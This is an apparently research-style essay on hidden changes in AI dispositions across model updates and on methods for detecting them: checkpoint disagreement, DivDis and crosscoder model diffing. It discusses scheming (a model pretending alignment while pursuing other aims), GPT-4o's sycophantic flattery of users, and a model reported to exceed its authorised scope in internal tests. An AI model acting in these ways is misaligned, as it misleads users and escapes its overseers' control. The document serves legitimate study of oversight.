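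Byrnes supports testing before release, but doesn't expect it to give high confidence in a system that keeps learning. He compares it to predicting humanity's future from its past, which he finds very uncertain despite abundant evidence about human behaviour. Supervision while the system runs seems more important to him, since people could then respond to ideas and options that no tester had anticipated.

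Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues consider the broader objection that trial and error may be enough, as it has been for making AI more capable. They answer with the history of steam engines. Engineers built the early ones largely by tinkering, but when they raised the pressures and temperatures, accidents became a problem and safety required a theory of heat. The comparison is a reason to distrust methods outside the conditions in which they have worked, but it can't establish how far present evaluations are from their limits.

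### From a possible change to a probable one

The four premises support the conclusion that a disposition *could* change unnoticed. How likely this is for a given system and disposition depends on four probabilities:

$$P(\text{hidden change}) = P(U)\,P(S \mid U)\,P(D \mid U, S)\,P(M \mid U, S, D)$$

Here $U$ means that the data do not determine the relevant behaviour, $S$ that a swap occurs, $D$ that the new mechanism behaves differently on inputs that matter, and $M$ that the checks miss the difference. If swaps are rare, the product is small no matter how uncertain the other factors are.

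Some people try to avoid measuring such probabilities by counting the possible outcomes. Belrose and Pope criticize a counting argument about *scheming*, in which an AI system pretends to be aligned while it pursues other aims. A schemer could have almost any goal and still score well in training, while a well-behaved system needs a fairly specific one. According to the argument, there are therefore "more" schemers, so training will probably produce one. A similar argument about swaps would be that most possible replacements for an honest mechanism are dishonest on some inputs.

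Belrose and Pope answer the counting argument with a parody. Suppose a network learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit all the examples has more than 430 million digits. Almost all of these functions give wrong answers on new pairs. By the same reasoning, networks should practically never learn to add, but they do.

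Networks can represent bad solutions even when ordinary training doesn't lead to them. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained classifiers to fail on new data. These classifiers reached nearly perfect training accuracy but less than 53% test accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Many of them lay close in weight space to an ordinary network's path through training, yet that network ended with 98.5% test accuracy.

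Several commenters replied that the parody should count settings of the network's weights instead of functions. Simple functions correspond to more settings than complicated ones do, so this count would correctly predict that networks generalise. On this view, a counting argument about goals can still work if it gives each goal a suitable probability. But then the conclusion depends mostly on those probabilities, and predicting the result requires knowing what training favours. In the two-input example, too, the starting weights determined which solution training found, regardless of how many others fitted the data.

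*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle (a straight line between two points on the circle) is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in that circle. The probability is 1/3 if one picks the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks its distance from the centre, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint. "At random" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the procedure. In the comments, the post's author compares this with biology. Perhaps only a tiny fraction of the possible DNA sequences for animals at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce legs, yet evolution has produced legs many times.

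The author still allows that counting gives some evidence, though less when the counted possibilities are further from how training works. This seems a better position than either extreme. Belrose and Pope put the probability of spontaneous scheming at perhaps 0.1% or less, but the success of networks on new sums can't support such a figure for hidden swaps. Their evidence shows that training strongly favours rules that generalise to new data of the same kind. Both rules in the grammar experiments generalised in this way, so this preference gives no reason to expect one rather than the other.

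The measured evidence is stronger for some of the four factors than for others. CoinRun shows that $U$ can occur even with a perfectly specified reward, and developers can lower $P(M \mid U, S, D)$ by testing more widely. The evidence for the second premise is the least direct. Direct evidence would be a pair of checkpoints like those from question formation, but differing in honesty or deference. The emergent-misalignment experiments don't provide this because they changed the data. Wen and colleagues' pretraining checkpoints responded in opposite directions to fine-tuning on insecure code, but that difference also appeared only after new training. The experiments closest to a pure swap involved mechanisms for selecting auxiliary verbs or character labels. $P(S \mid U)$ could be very low if independent networks usually converge on the same mechanism for a disposition. There is no good estimate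 of it for any disposition that matters for safety.

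## Model updates that passed their tests and behaved differently in use

Companies regularly replace their AI models with newer versions, and users sometimes find that a version that did well in testing behaves differently in practice. A hidden change of mechanism could explain the difference, but it is hard to confirm because an update usually changes the training data, the training objective or the entire model, and any of these can alter behaviour by itself. Outsiders can also rarely inspect the weights, so most of the evidence comes from outputs.

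### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. Three days later, the company began to withdraw the update because the model had become *sycophantic*, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats a Bloomberg example in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and ChatGPT supplied lines that celebrated hunger.

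In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the behavior to focusing too much on short-term feedback. Its second account describes the reinforcement learning in more detail: the model writes responses, several reward signals rate them, and training makes the higher-rated responses more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

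Some invented numbers show how harmless changes can add up in this way. Suppose the main signal rates a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while user feedback rates the flattering answer 2 points above the frank one. If user feedback has weight $w$ and the main signal has weight $1 - w$, the frank answer's overall advantage is

$$(1 - w) - 2w = 1 - 3w$$

At $w = 0.2$ the advantage is 0.4. A change that raises $w$ to 0.3 reduces the advantage to 0.1, so a developer who tests that change alone finds that training still rewards frankness. Two such changes together raise $w$ to 0.4, where the advantage is −0.2 and training favours flattery.

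OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update, which use fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares the results, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its release evaluations measured it. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

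Neither account reports measurements of the model's internals, so there is no published internal evidence that the model swapped mechanisms. The change in rewards is also enough to explain the new behaviour. If users rate agreeable answers higher, a model that flatters them gets more reward, much as the skin-lesion classifier scored better by using surgical ink.

The failure also differs from the one that the argument about dispositions predicts, because it appeared in ordinary conversations and did not depend on unfamiliar inputs. The A/B test probably included many sycophantic replies, but it measured user approval, which a sycophantic model is good at getting. A larger A/B test of the same kind might only have made OpenAI more confident in the update.

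Before restoring the old version, OpenAI changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and says this quickly reduced much of the harm. The updated weights could therefore still produce more balanced answers. This could mean that the new instructions reactivated an older mechanism, but a single mechanism that takes instructions into account would respond in the same way.

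### A test that contained only prime numbers

A faulty test can also make an update appear to have destroyed an ability. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In the first edition of the paper, they asked each version whether 500 different numbers were prime and told it to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%.

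Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. A model that always answers "prime" gets full marks on it without doing any arithmetic. The table compares four possible rules on this test and on two kinds of composite number (a number with factors other than 1 and itself) between 1,000 and 20,000.

| Rule | Primes | Composites with no factor below 30 | Randomly chosen composites |
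|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "prime" | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Always answer "composite" | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Look only for factors below 30 | 100% | 0% | about 95% |
| Look for every possible factor | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Three of the four rules can't be told apart by their performance on primes. Composites distinguish "always prime" from full computation, but few of them expose the third rule, because only about 900 of the nearly 17,000 composites in this range have no factor below 30.

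Narayanan and Kapoor tested the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes. The March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four models were equally bad at the task and that the updates had mainly changed which answer they guessed. The models' written reasoning supported this, since they often listed the divisors they needed to check and then gave an answer without dividing by any of them.

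Chen and colleagues later added 500 composites to their test, and in the revised paper GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. A model that always answered "composite" would score about the same as the June version. The March score is harder to explain by pure guessing. If that version still got 97.6% of the primes right, it must have got about 70% of the composites right. But the added composites came from the whole range, so most had a small factor, and a model that noticed some of these factors could reach 70% and still fail on nearly all of Narayanan and Kapoor's numbers. Both results could therefore be correct, but accuracy alone can't confirm that GPT-4 worked this way.

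What changed inside GPT-4 is unknown. The June version also stopped writing out its reasoning, and its average response shrank from 821 characters to about four. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute such changes to fine-tuning, which they believe can bring out or suppress abilities that pretraining has already created. They speculate that one version saw more fine-tuning questions about primes and the other more about composites. These changes might involve a mechanism swap, but the researchers could only send the models questions and read the answers, so they could not check. A swap would not have been hidden in any case, because the two versions gave opposite answers on the first test.

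#### Correct code that would not run

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4 on programming problems by asking for code only and sending each response unedited to an automatic judge. The share of responses that ran and passed fell from 52% for the March version to 10% for the June version. The June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, which made the response invalid as a program. When the researchers removed everything except the code, the June version passed 70% of the problems and the March version still passed 52%.

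The same responses therefore show a loss of 42 points or a gain of 18, depending on the comparison. The loss is real for someone whose software runs the output directly. But the second comparison is much better evidence of how the model writes programs, and it gives no reason to think that a worse mechanism had taken over.

Some of the other changes involved dispositions. GPT-4 gave an opinion on 97.6% of survey questions in March and 22.1% in June. It directly answered 21% of sensitive questions in March and 5% in June, and with a *jailbreak* (a prompt designed to get around a model's restrictions) the share fell from 78% to 31%. Chen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had strengthened the safety measures. If so, the developer deliberately changed a disposition a great deal within three months. Over the same period, GPT-4's score on a medical licensing exam fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%,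 so someone who tracked only the exam would have seen little sign of the change.

### Negative flips

Even on the medical exam, 12.2% of GPT-4's answers changed between March and June, almost three times the change in its score. Some of the new answers corrected old mistakes, which partly offset the new mistakes.

A *negative flip* is an item that the old model gets right and the new model gets wrong. A *positive flip* is the reverse. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, defined the *negative flip rate* for a test of $N$ items as

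$$\text{NFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left(\hat{y}_i^{\text{new}} \neq y_i,\ \hat{y}_i^{\text{old}} = y_i\right)$$

Here $y_i$ is the correct answer to item $i$, $\hat{y}_i^{\text{old}}$ and $\hat{y}_i^{\text{new}}$ are the two models' answers, and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. If PFR is the corresponding rate of positive flips, then

$$\text{accuracy}_{\text{new}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{old}} = \text{PFR} - \text{NFR}$$

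The change in accuracy shows only the difference between the share of answers an update corrects and the share it makes wrong. If an update raises accuracy from 70% to 72% on a 1,000-item test, it has corrected 20 more answers than it has made wrong.

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model right** | 640 | 60 |
| **Old model wrong** | 80 | 220 |

The new model gets 20 more items right, but 140 items have flipped, including 60 that the old model got right, so the negative flip rate is 6%. With the same two accuracies, the rate could be anywhere from 0% to 28%, reaching 28% if the old model had got all 280 of the new model's mistakes right. For the medical exam, the reported figures imply that between 4.2% and 8.2% of all items were negative flips.

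Some researchers divide by the number of items the old model got right, which gives 60/700, or 8.6%, in this example. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) uses this version. Rates from different studies are comparable only if the studies define the denominator the same way.

Neither version counts items on which the model replaces one wrong answer with another. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, argue that these should count, because users may have learned to work around a model's familiar mistakes. To reduce negative flips after an update, they train a small add-on to imitate the old model wherever the add-on's own prediction is wrong, and the new model elsewhere. This cut negative flips by up to 40%.

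A negative flip is weak evidence that a network has changed mechanism. Replacing one of the ResNet-50 copies trained by D'Amour and colleagues with another would have produced many flips in both directions, although the copies came from separate training runs. In *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021) also found that negative flips were common in text classifiers even after the slightest changes to training.

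### Flips between recent GPT models

Language models are harder to compare because the same model can answer a question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, therefore asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the same 900 questions 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably changed only if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the difference was statistically significant after a correction for testing many questions. When they randomly reassigned the responses between the two models being compared 1,000 times, the procedure found practically no reliable changes, so chance can't explain the results.

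The questions came from SuperGPQA (specialist knowledge), the harder part of Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics) and IFBench (following precise instructions).

| Update | Benchmark | Change in average score | Items reliably better | Items reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 points | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Omni-MATH | +7.3 points | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | IFBench | +1.9 points | 11.3% | 8.3% |
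| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 points | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Omni-MATH | −4.1 points | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | IFBench | −3.9 points | 6.7% | 13.3% |

In every row, some items improved and others got worse. On IFBench, the first update raised the average by 1.9 points, but about one item in twelve became reliably worse. The second update also reversed some of the first update's changes. On Omni-MATH, 23% of items changed in the first update and 24% in the second, but only 15% differed between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

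Asking each question only once would have missed many regressions and falsely suggested others. Xu and Wu tested this by picking one of the 50 responses at random for each model and item. Across all their comparisons, including the direct one from GPT-5.4 to Sol, the single responses went from right to wrong in only 87 of the 202 reliable regressions. They also showed 88 apparent regressions on items that had not reliably got worse. A developer who investigated each right-to-wrong change from a single run would spend about half the time on the wrong items.

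The 3.9-point fall on IFBench was measured with a strict scorer. With a looser scorer, which first removes small differences in format, the fall was 0.04 points. Almost all of the apparent decline in following instructions was therefore a decline in exact formatting, a problem similar to the marks around GPT-4's code.

These percentages are probably higher than they would be for a typical workload, because Xu and Wu deliberately chose benchmarks on which the models sometimes fail. The study also provides no internal evidence that a model swapped mechanisms, because Xu and Wu had no access to the models' weights. They compared successive products, which OpenAI may have trained separately.

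*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) found similar regressions when language models judged how relevant documents were to a search. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite did better overall than version 3.1, but got 5.7% of the judgements that version 3.1 had made correctly wrong. Returning to an older model also loses correct judgements. With the same prompt, moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of Llama 3's correct judgements, while moving back lost 21.8% of Llama 3.1's.

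#### Updates to models with open weights

Researchers can look inside models whose developers publish the weights. Sheng and Lu studied six updates to models of 7 to 9 billion parameters in the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, and tried to predict which items would become negative flips.

The old model's low confidence explains many negative flips, in which an update turns a correct answer into a wrong one, on multiple-choice questions but few on programming problems. Flips on items where the old model was close to guessing need no deeper explanation. Sheng and Lu compared random negative flips with random items that stayed correct, and measured how often the old model had been less confident about the flip. Chance would give 50%. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult knowledge questions, the figure was between 74% and 84% for the five updates in which the two models had comparable ability.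 On HumanEval, a small set of programming problems, it was between 44% and 64%.

For three of the updates, Sheng and Lu could also measure how far the last layer's activity had moved between versions on the same text. The size of this shift helped predict flips on harder mathematics problems for two of them, but it was little better than chance on a set of school mathematics problems. Even a strong result would not have identified a mechanism because, as in the waterbird example, answers can change while the features stay the same. Sheng and Lu suggest a reason for the differences between tasks, which they call a hypothesis, not a mechanistic explanation.

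### Faults outside the weights

Answers can get worse even when the model has not changed. In August and early September 2025, users complained about the quality of Anthropic's Claude models. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) traced the problem to faults in the systems that run the models. One fault sent some requests to the wrong type of server. Others interfered with the selection of the next token, so that an answer in English might contain Thai or Chinese characters. Anthropic's evaluations had not detected the decline, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes.

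A mechanism swap cannot have caused this incident, because training had not changed the weights. From outside, it still looked much like a bad model update, with acceptable test results followed by complaints. The incident is a reason to be sceptical when users infer from worse answers alone that a model has changed.

A release can also cause trouble when developers look only at typical use. Xu and Wu cite a July 2026 public statement by Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI that, before launching GPT-5.6 Sol, his team had concentrated on average and median usage and missed cases in which usage was much higher. Xu and Wu's measurements on IFBench show the same pattern. From GPT-5.5 to Sol, the median request grew by 13%, from 992 to 1,118 tokens, while the 95th percentile grew by 68%, from 3,339 to 5,613. A longer response costs more, but its length is weak evidence of which mechanism produced it.

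### Problems found before public release

Developers sometimes find the problem in time. In July 2026, OpenAI described a long-horizon model, one built to work on a task for an extended period, whose problems appeared in internal use. Short tests can easily miss behaviour that emerges only late in a long task, so internal use can cover situations that the evaluations leave out. GPT-4o's testers also became uneasy through hands-on use, but OpenAI released that model anyway.

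Internal tests of GPT-6.1 Astra did reveal a problem before release. Reuters (September 2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in those tests, and that OpenAI had dropped the public release planned for October. This is a counterexample to any claim that developers check dispositions only on easy inputs, or that they always release a model with good average scores.

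Neither case is evidence of a mechanism swap. A model that exceeds its authority in a test may have done so since early in training, or may have learned to at some point without ever having had a reliable tendency to stay within its limits. Distinguishing a swap from these possibilities would require comparing the model with its earlier checkpoints.

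## Tests that could reveal a hidden change of mechanism

Random testing can easily miss a mechanism swap, because the test may not include any disambiguating inputs. Suppose that these make up a fraction $p$ of what users send, and that a developer draws $N$ test inputs independently from the same source. The probability that the test contains none of them is

$$(1-p)^N$$

If the old and new mechanisms give different outputs on 1 in 100,000 inputs, a test set of 10,000 randomly drawn inputs has about a 90% chance of containing none of these inputs. If users later send the model 100 million inputs, the mechanisms will differ on about 1,000 of them.

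Real test questions are rarely independent. Suppose the 10,000 questions are 100 templates with 100 variants each, and either all variants of a template separate the two mechanisms or none do. The test is then equivalent to only 100 independent draws, and the chance of missing the change rises to 99.9%. If the source of the questions never produces inputs that separate the mechanisms, adding more questions from it won't help.

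Stress tests like those D'Amour and colleagues ran on models trained with different random seeds avoid the sampling problem, but the tester must already know which weakness to probe. Other methods need less advance knowledge.

### Disagreement between checkpoints

The simplest method is to run two checkpoints on the same unfamiliar inputs and count how often their answers differ. The inputs do not need labels, so the developer can use a very large collection of them. In question formation, for example, checkpoints from before and after a complete switch would disagree on almost all disambiguating sentences.

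Disagreement between models can also indicate how often they are wrong. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained image classifiers on 10,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Networks that differed only in their initial weights had an average test error of 33.7%, and pairs of them disagreed on 30.7% of the test images. Two networks with that error rate could disagree on anywhere from 0% to 67.4% of the images, so the close match needs an explanation.

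Jiang and colleagues proved that the disagreement rate between two networks equals their error rate on average if the networks are *calibrated* as a group, meaning that the share of networks choosing an answer matches how often that answer is right. For example, if 90% of networks call each picture in a set a cat and 10% call it a dog, two randomly chosen networks disagree on 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the pictures. If 90% of the pictures really show cats, a randomly chosen network is also wrong on 18%. But if every network instead calls all of these pictures cats, the disagreement rate is zero and the error rate is 10%.

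Calibration can fail on unfamiliar data. When the researchers trained networks on one style of picture and tested them on another, disagreement stayed close to error for most pairs of styles if the networks were pretrained. The exceptions were networks trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, and networks trained on sketches and tested on photographs. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022) reports that calibration can get worse as disagreement rises, which is when a developer most needs the estimate. Checking calibration on new data also requires labels, which the method was meant to avoid.

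#### Agreement on the line

A related method uses the tendency of familiar and unfamiliar accuracy to rise together across models. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that when the two accuracies lie on a line, the rates at which pairs of neural networks agree lie on nearly the same line. The developer can therefore fit the line without labels for the unfamiliar data:

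1. Measure how often each pair of models agrees on familiar inputs ($\text{Agr}_{\text{ID}}$) and on unfamiliar ones ($\text{Agr}_{\text{OOD}}$).
2. Fit $\Phi^{-1}(\text{Agr}_{\text{OOD}}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{Agr}_{\text{ID}}) + b$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function and spreads out values near 0% and 100%.
3. Put each model's familiar accuracy into the same formula to predict its unfamiliar accuracy.

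For CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set in the style of CIFAR-10, the fit gave $a = 0.857$ and $b = -0.205$. For a model with 95% accuracy on the original test, this fit predicts about 88.6% on the new one, while the line through the models' true accuracies gives 87.9%.

A refined version, which also uses each model's own agreement with the others, had an average error of 1.1 points on CIFAR-10.1 but 5.5 points on tumour images from an unfamiliar hospital. The agreement rates for the tumour data did not form a clear line either, so a developer would have had some warning. The method also worked on checkpoints from a single run, with an average error of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 points on a similar new test set for ImageNet.

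Exceptions to the line are more useful than the line itself for finding a hidden swap. Two checkpoints, one from before a swap and one from after, should agree far more on familiar inputs than on unfamiliar ones, which would put the pair well below the line. Baek and colleagues did not test this use. The developer would need a baseline, such as the disagreement between neighbouring checkpoints, because networks often disagree without following different rules.

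#### Shared mistakes

If two checkpoints agree on an input, they may both be wrong. Separately developed language models often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models agree more often when they are wrong. Two checkpoints of one model are much more alike than these models, so they probably share even more mistakes.

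Zero disagreement between the two checkpoints is evidence that the network's behaviour on the tested inputs did not change. That behaviour could still be wrong, and the mechanism could have changed before the earlier checkpoint.

### Training a network to disagree with itself

Instead of waiting for two checkpoints to differ, a developer can search for other rules that fit the same labelled data. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, give one network several *output heads*, which are final layers that each produce their own answer from shared features. The method, called DivDis, trains the heads to agree with the labels on the training data but to give statistically independent answers on a second, unlabelled collection. It minimises

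$$\sum_i \left(E_i + \lambda_2 R_i\right) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} I_{ij}$$

Here $E_i$ is the ordinary loss of head $i$ on the labelled data. $I_{ij}$ is the *mutual information* between the answers of heads $i$ and $j$ on the unlabelled data, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's. The penalty $R_i$ keeps head $i$ from giving every unlabelled input the same answer, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are the weights on $I_{ij}$ and $R_i$.

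The waterbird example shows why the method penalises mutual information instead of rewarding disagreement. Suppose the unlabelled collection has equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds, and half of each kind appear against the wrong background.

| What the two heads use | Images on which they disagree | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Background and background | 0% | 0.69 |
| Background and the reverse of background | 100% | 0.69 |
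| Background and bird | 50% | 0 |

The second pair of heads disagrees on every image but still covers only one feature. The third pair covers both, and its heads disagree on exactly those images where bird and background conflict. DivDis ranks the unlabelled images by how far apart the heads' answers are. A person labels the few at the top, and DivDis keeps the head that gets most of them right. The ranking therefore identifies inputs that distinguish the two features, even if nobody suspected beforehand that the background mattered.

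Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on a version of Waterbirds whose labelled images all had matching backgrounds. It reached 82.4% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 34.8% for an ensemble of two ordinary networks. Choosing the better of the two ordinary networks raised their score only to 36.0%, so most of the gain came from training the heads to differ. With four labelled images from the new distribution, DivDis did better than last-layer retraining with 128. DivDis did worse on the original CelebA data, where it reached 55.0% on the worst group, compared with 81.1% for a rival method tuned with group labels.

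The method fails if all the unlabelled images, like the training images, show birds on matching backgrounds. A head that classifies the bird and a head that classifies the background would then give identical answers, and their mutual information would again be 0.69. Training could reduce it only by making a head misclassify some of the images, and the ranking could not find a waterbird on land because the collection would contain none.

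Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, train several models to differ in their sensitivity to the input instead of in their answers. They penalise the squared cosine of the angle between the models' *input gradients*, which measure how the output changes with each part of the input. In the two-input example, $y = x_1$ has gradient (1, 0) and $y = x_2$ has gradient (0, 1). These are perpendicular, so the penalty is zero.

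In high-dimensional inputs such as photographs, many perpendicular directions have no practical meaning, like a change in one isolated pixel. A second penalty therefore keeps the gradients close to directions in which natural examples vary, which the method learns from unlabelled data. This gives the method the same weakness as DivDis. In the two-input example, if the two inputs are also always equal in the unlabelled data, that data varies only along (1, 1). The only zero-error rule whose gradient lies in that direction is the average of the two inputs, so the penalty would discourage both of the rules that the developer wanted to tell apart.

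A developer could run old and new checkpoints on the inputs that either method finds, to check for a swap between the rules that method discovered. Neither study tried this. The DivDis loss requires answers from a fixed list, so someone testing a language model's honesty would first have to reduce its free text to a few categories.

### Comparing two models' internal activity

Researchers call the comparison of two models' internals *model diffing*. One tool for it is the *crosscoder*, which describes the activity of both models with a shared dictionary. It runs the same text through an old and a new model, records the activity at one layer of each, and learns to rebuild both records from a limited number of dictionary entries, called *latents*:

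$$\tilde{h}^{\text{old}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{old}} + b^{\text{old}}, \qquad \tilde{h}^{\text{new}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{new}} + b^{\text{new}}$$

$f_j(x)$ is how strongly latent $j$ is active on text $x$, and is the same for both models. Each model has its own direction $d_j$ for the latent and its own constant $b$. If $d_j^{\text{old}}$ has length near zero and $d_j^{\text{new}}$ does not, the latent seems to exist only in the new model.

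#### Differences that were artefacts

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. The original type of crosscoder found 3,176 latents that seemed to belong only to the chat version, but most turned out to be artefacts.

The cause was a penalty on the lengths of the directions, which keeps the number of active latents small. Suppose a concept contributes 1.0 to the chat model's activity and 0.1 to the base model's, and training minimises the squared error plus 0.4 times the length. The best lengths are 0.8 and 0, so the concept looks new in the chat model even though the base model also has it. The penalty also allowed the crosscoder to store one shared concept as two latents, one for each model. The researchers found such pairs pointing in exactly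 the same direction.

A check on each suspicious latent measured how well its chat direction explained the base model's activity. Most chat-only latents passed this check in a crosscoder trained with BatchTopK, which keeps only the most active latents instead of using a length penalty. Some of these latents responded to false statements by the user, and others to different kinds of request that the chat model refuses.

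Even this dictionary was incomplete. When Minder and colleagues used everything in it to try to turn the base model's activity into the chat model's, they closed 59% of the gap between the resulting outputs and the chat model's own. Over full responses, the activity that the dictionary failed to rebuild accounted for at least as much of the difference as the activity it did rebuild. Barez and colleagues warn that false positives may persist even with BatchTopK, because fine-tuning can rotate an old feature's direction and make it look new. They recommend treating features that seem exclusive to one model as hypotheses.

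#### Small changes and different architectures

Crosscoders can also miss real changes. A narrow change in behaviour may affect little of a model's activity, so missing it adds little to the error that the crosscoder is trained to minimise. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) added a loss for the difference between the two models' activity and reserved 80% of the dictionary for latents that can explain this difference. It was tested on ten models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, each fine-tuned to have a known peculiarity, such as a false belief, a secret word or emergent misalignment.

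In all ten cases, the method found latents that changed the relevant behaviour when the researchers strengthened or weakened them. Earlier crosscoders did not find latents with comparable effects, but a simpler method without a dictionary did about as well. Because somebody had deliberately altered every model, the results give little evidence of how often the method would raise a false alarm on an ordinary update.

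*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compares models of different designs by giving each its own section of the crosscoder's dictionary of features. Jiralerspong and Bricken did not specify which differences to look for, and the method found a feature in Qwen3-8B that controls agreement with Chinese Communist Party positions and one in Llama 3.1 8B for claims of American superiority. In a simulation where the real differences were known, it recovered more of them than standard crosscoders but generally also reported more false ones. They suggest that model diffing might have flagged the sycophantic GPT-4o update before release, but they had no way to test that.

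These studies compare finished models. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) is closer to what a developer would need to find swaps, because it applies crosscoders to two or three pretraining checkpoints of the same model. It found some features that the checkpoints shared and others specific to one checkpoint. When the checkpoints were far apart in training, more of the dictionary went unused and the reconstruction was slightly worse, so a developer would probably get better results from closely spaced checkpoints.

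Simpler methods may sometimes be enough. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) found that a pipeline in which a language model proposes the differences was competitive with one based on a sparse dictionary. Counting internal changes seems less promising, as do the complexity measures that Wen and colleagues tried. *Phase Transition Frequency as a Training-Time Predictor of Test Accuracy in ResNets* (Jithendrakumar, 2026) found that the number of sudden reorganisations in fine-tuned image networks had a correlation of −0.84 with ordinary CIFAR-10 accuracy, but only −0.19 with accuracy on corrupted images.

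Like CKA, a crosscoder can miss a swap that only reweights existing features, as in the waterbird example, because every latent would look shared. The developer would have to compare a later stage of the computation, or intervene on the features and measure how much each affects the output.

### What a clean result would mean

Suppose a developer finds no disagreement between two checkpoints, no alternative rule that they treat differently, and no latent that only one of them has. The disagreement test gives the most definite conclusion. If the checkpoints disagreed on more than about $3/N$ of the inputs from some source, $N$ independent draws would have a 95% chance of revealing at least one disagreement. After 300,000 matching answers, the developer can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1 in 100,000. That still allows up to 1,000 disagreements in 100 million uses, and it applies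 only to the source sampled.

The other two results add some assurance, but less than they would if the three tests were independent. If each test had a 20% chance of missing a swap and the misses were independent, all three would miss it only 0.8% of the time. But the developer will probably use the same collection of unlabelled text for all three tests. If there is a 15% chance that this collection has no input on which the two mechanisms give different outputs, and every test needs such an input to detect the swap, the chance of missing it is at least 15%.

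The developer can measure part of the risk that a test will miss a change by running it on a model known to have changed. The question-formation networks would suit this well, because they are small and researchers have already shown that some of them switch rules. If a test finds no difference between checkpoints from before and after such a switch, it would give little reassurance when it also finds no change in a larger model.
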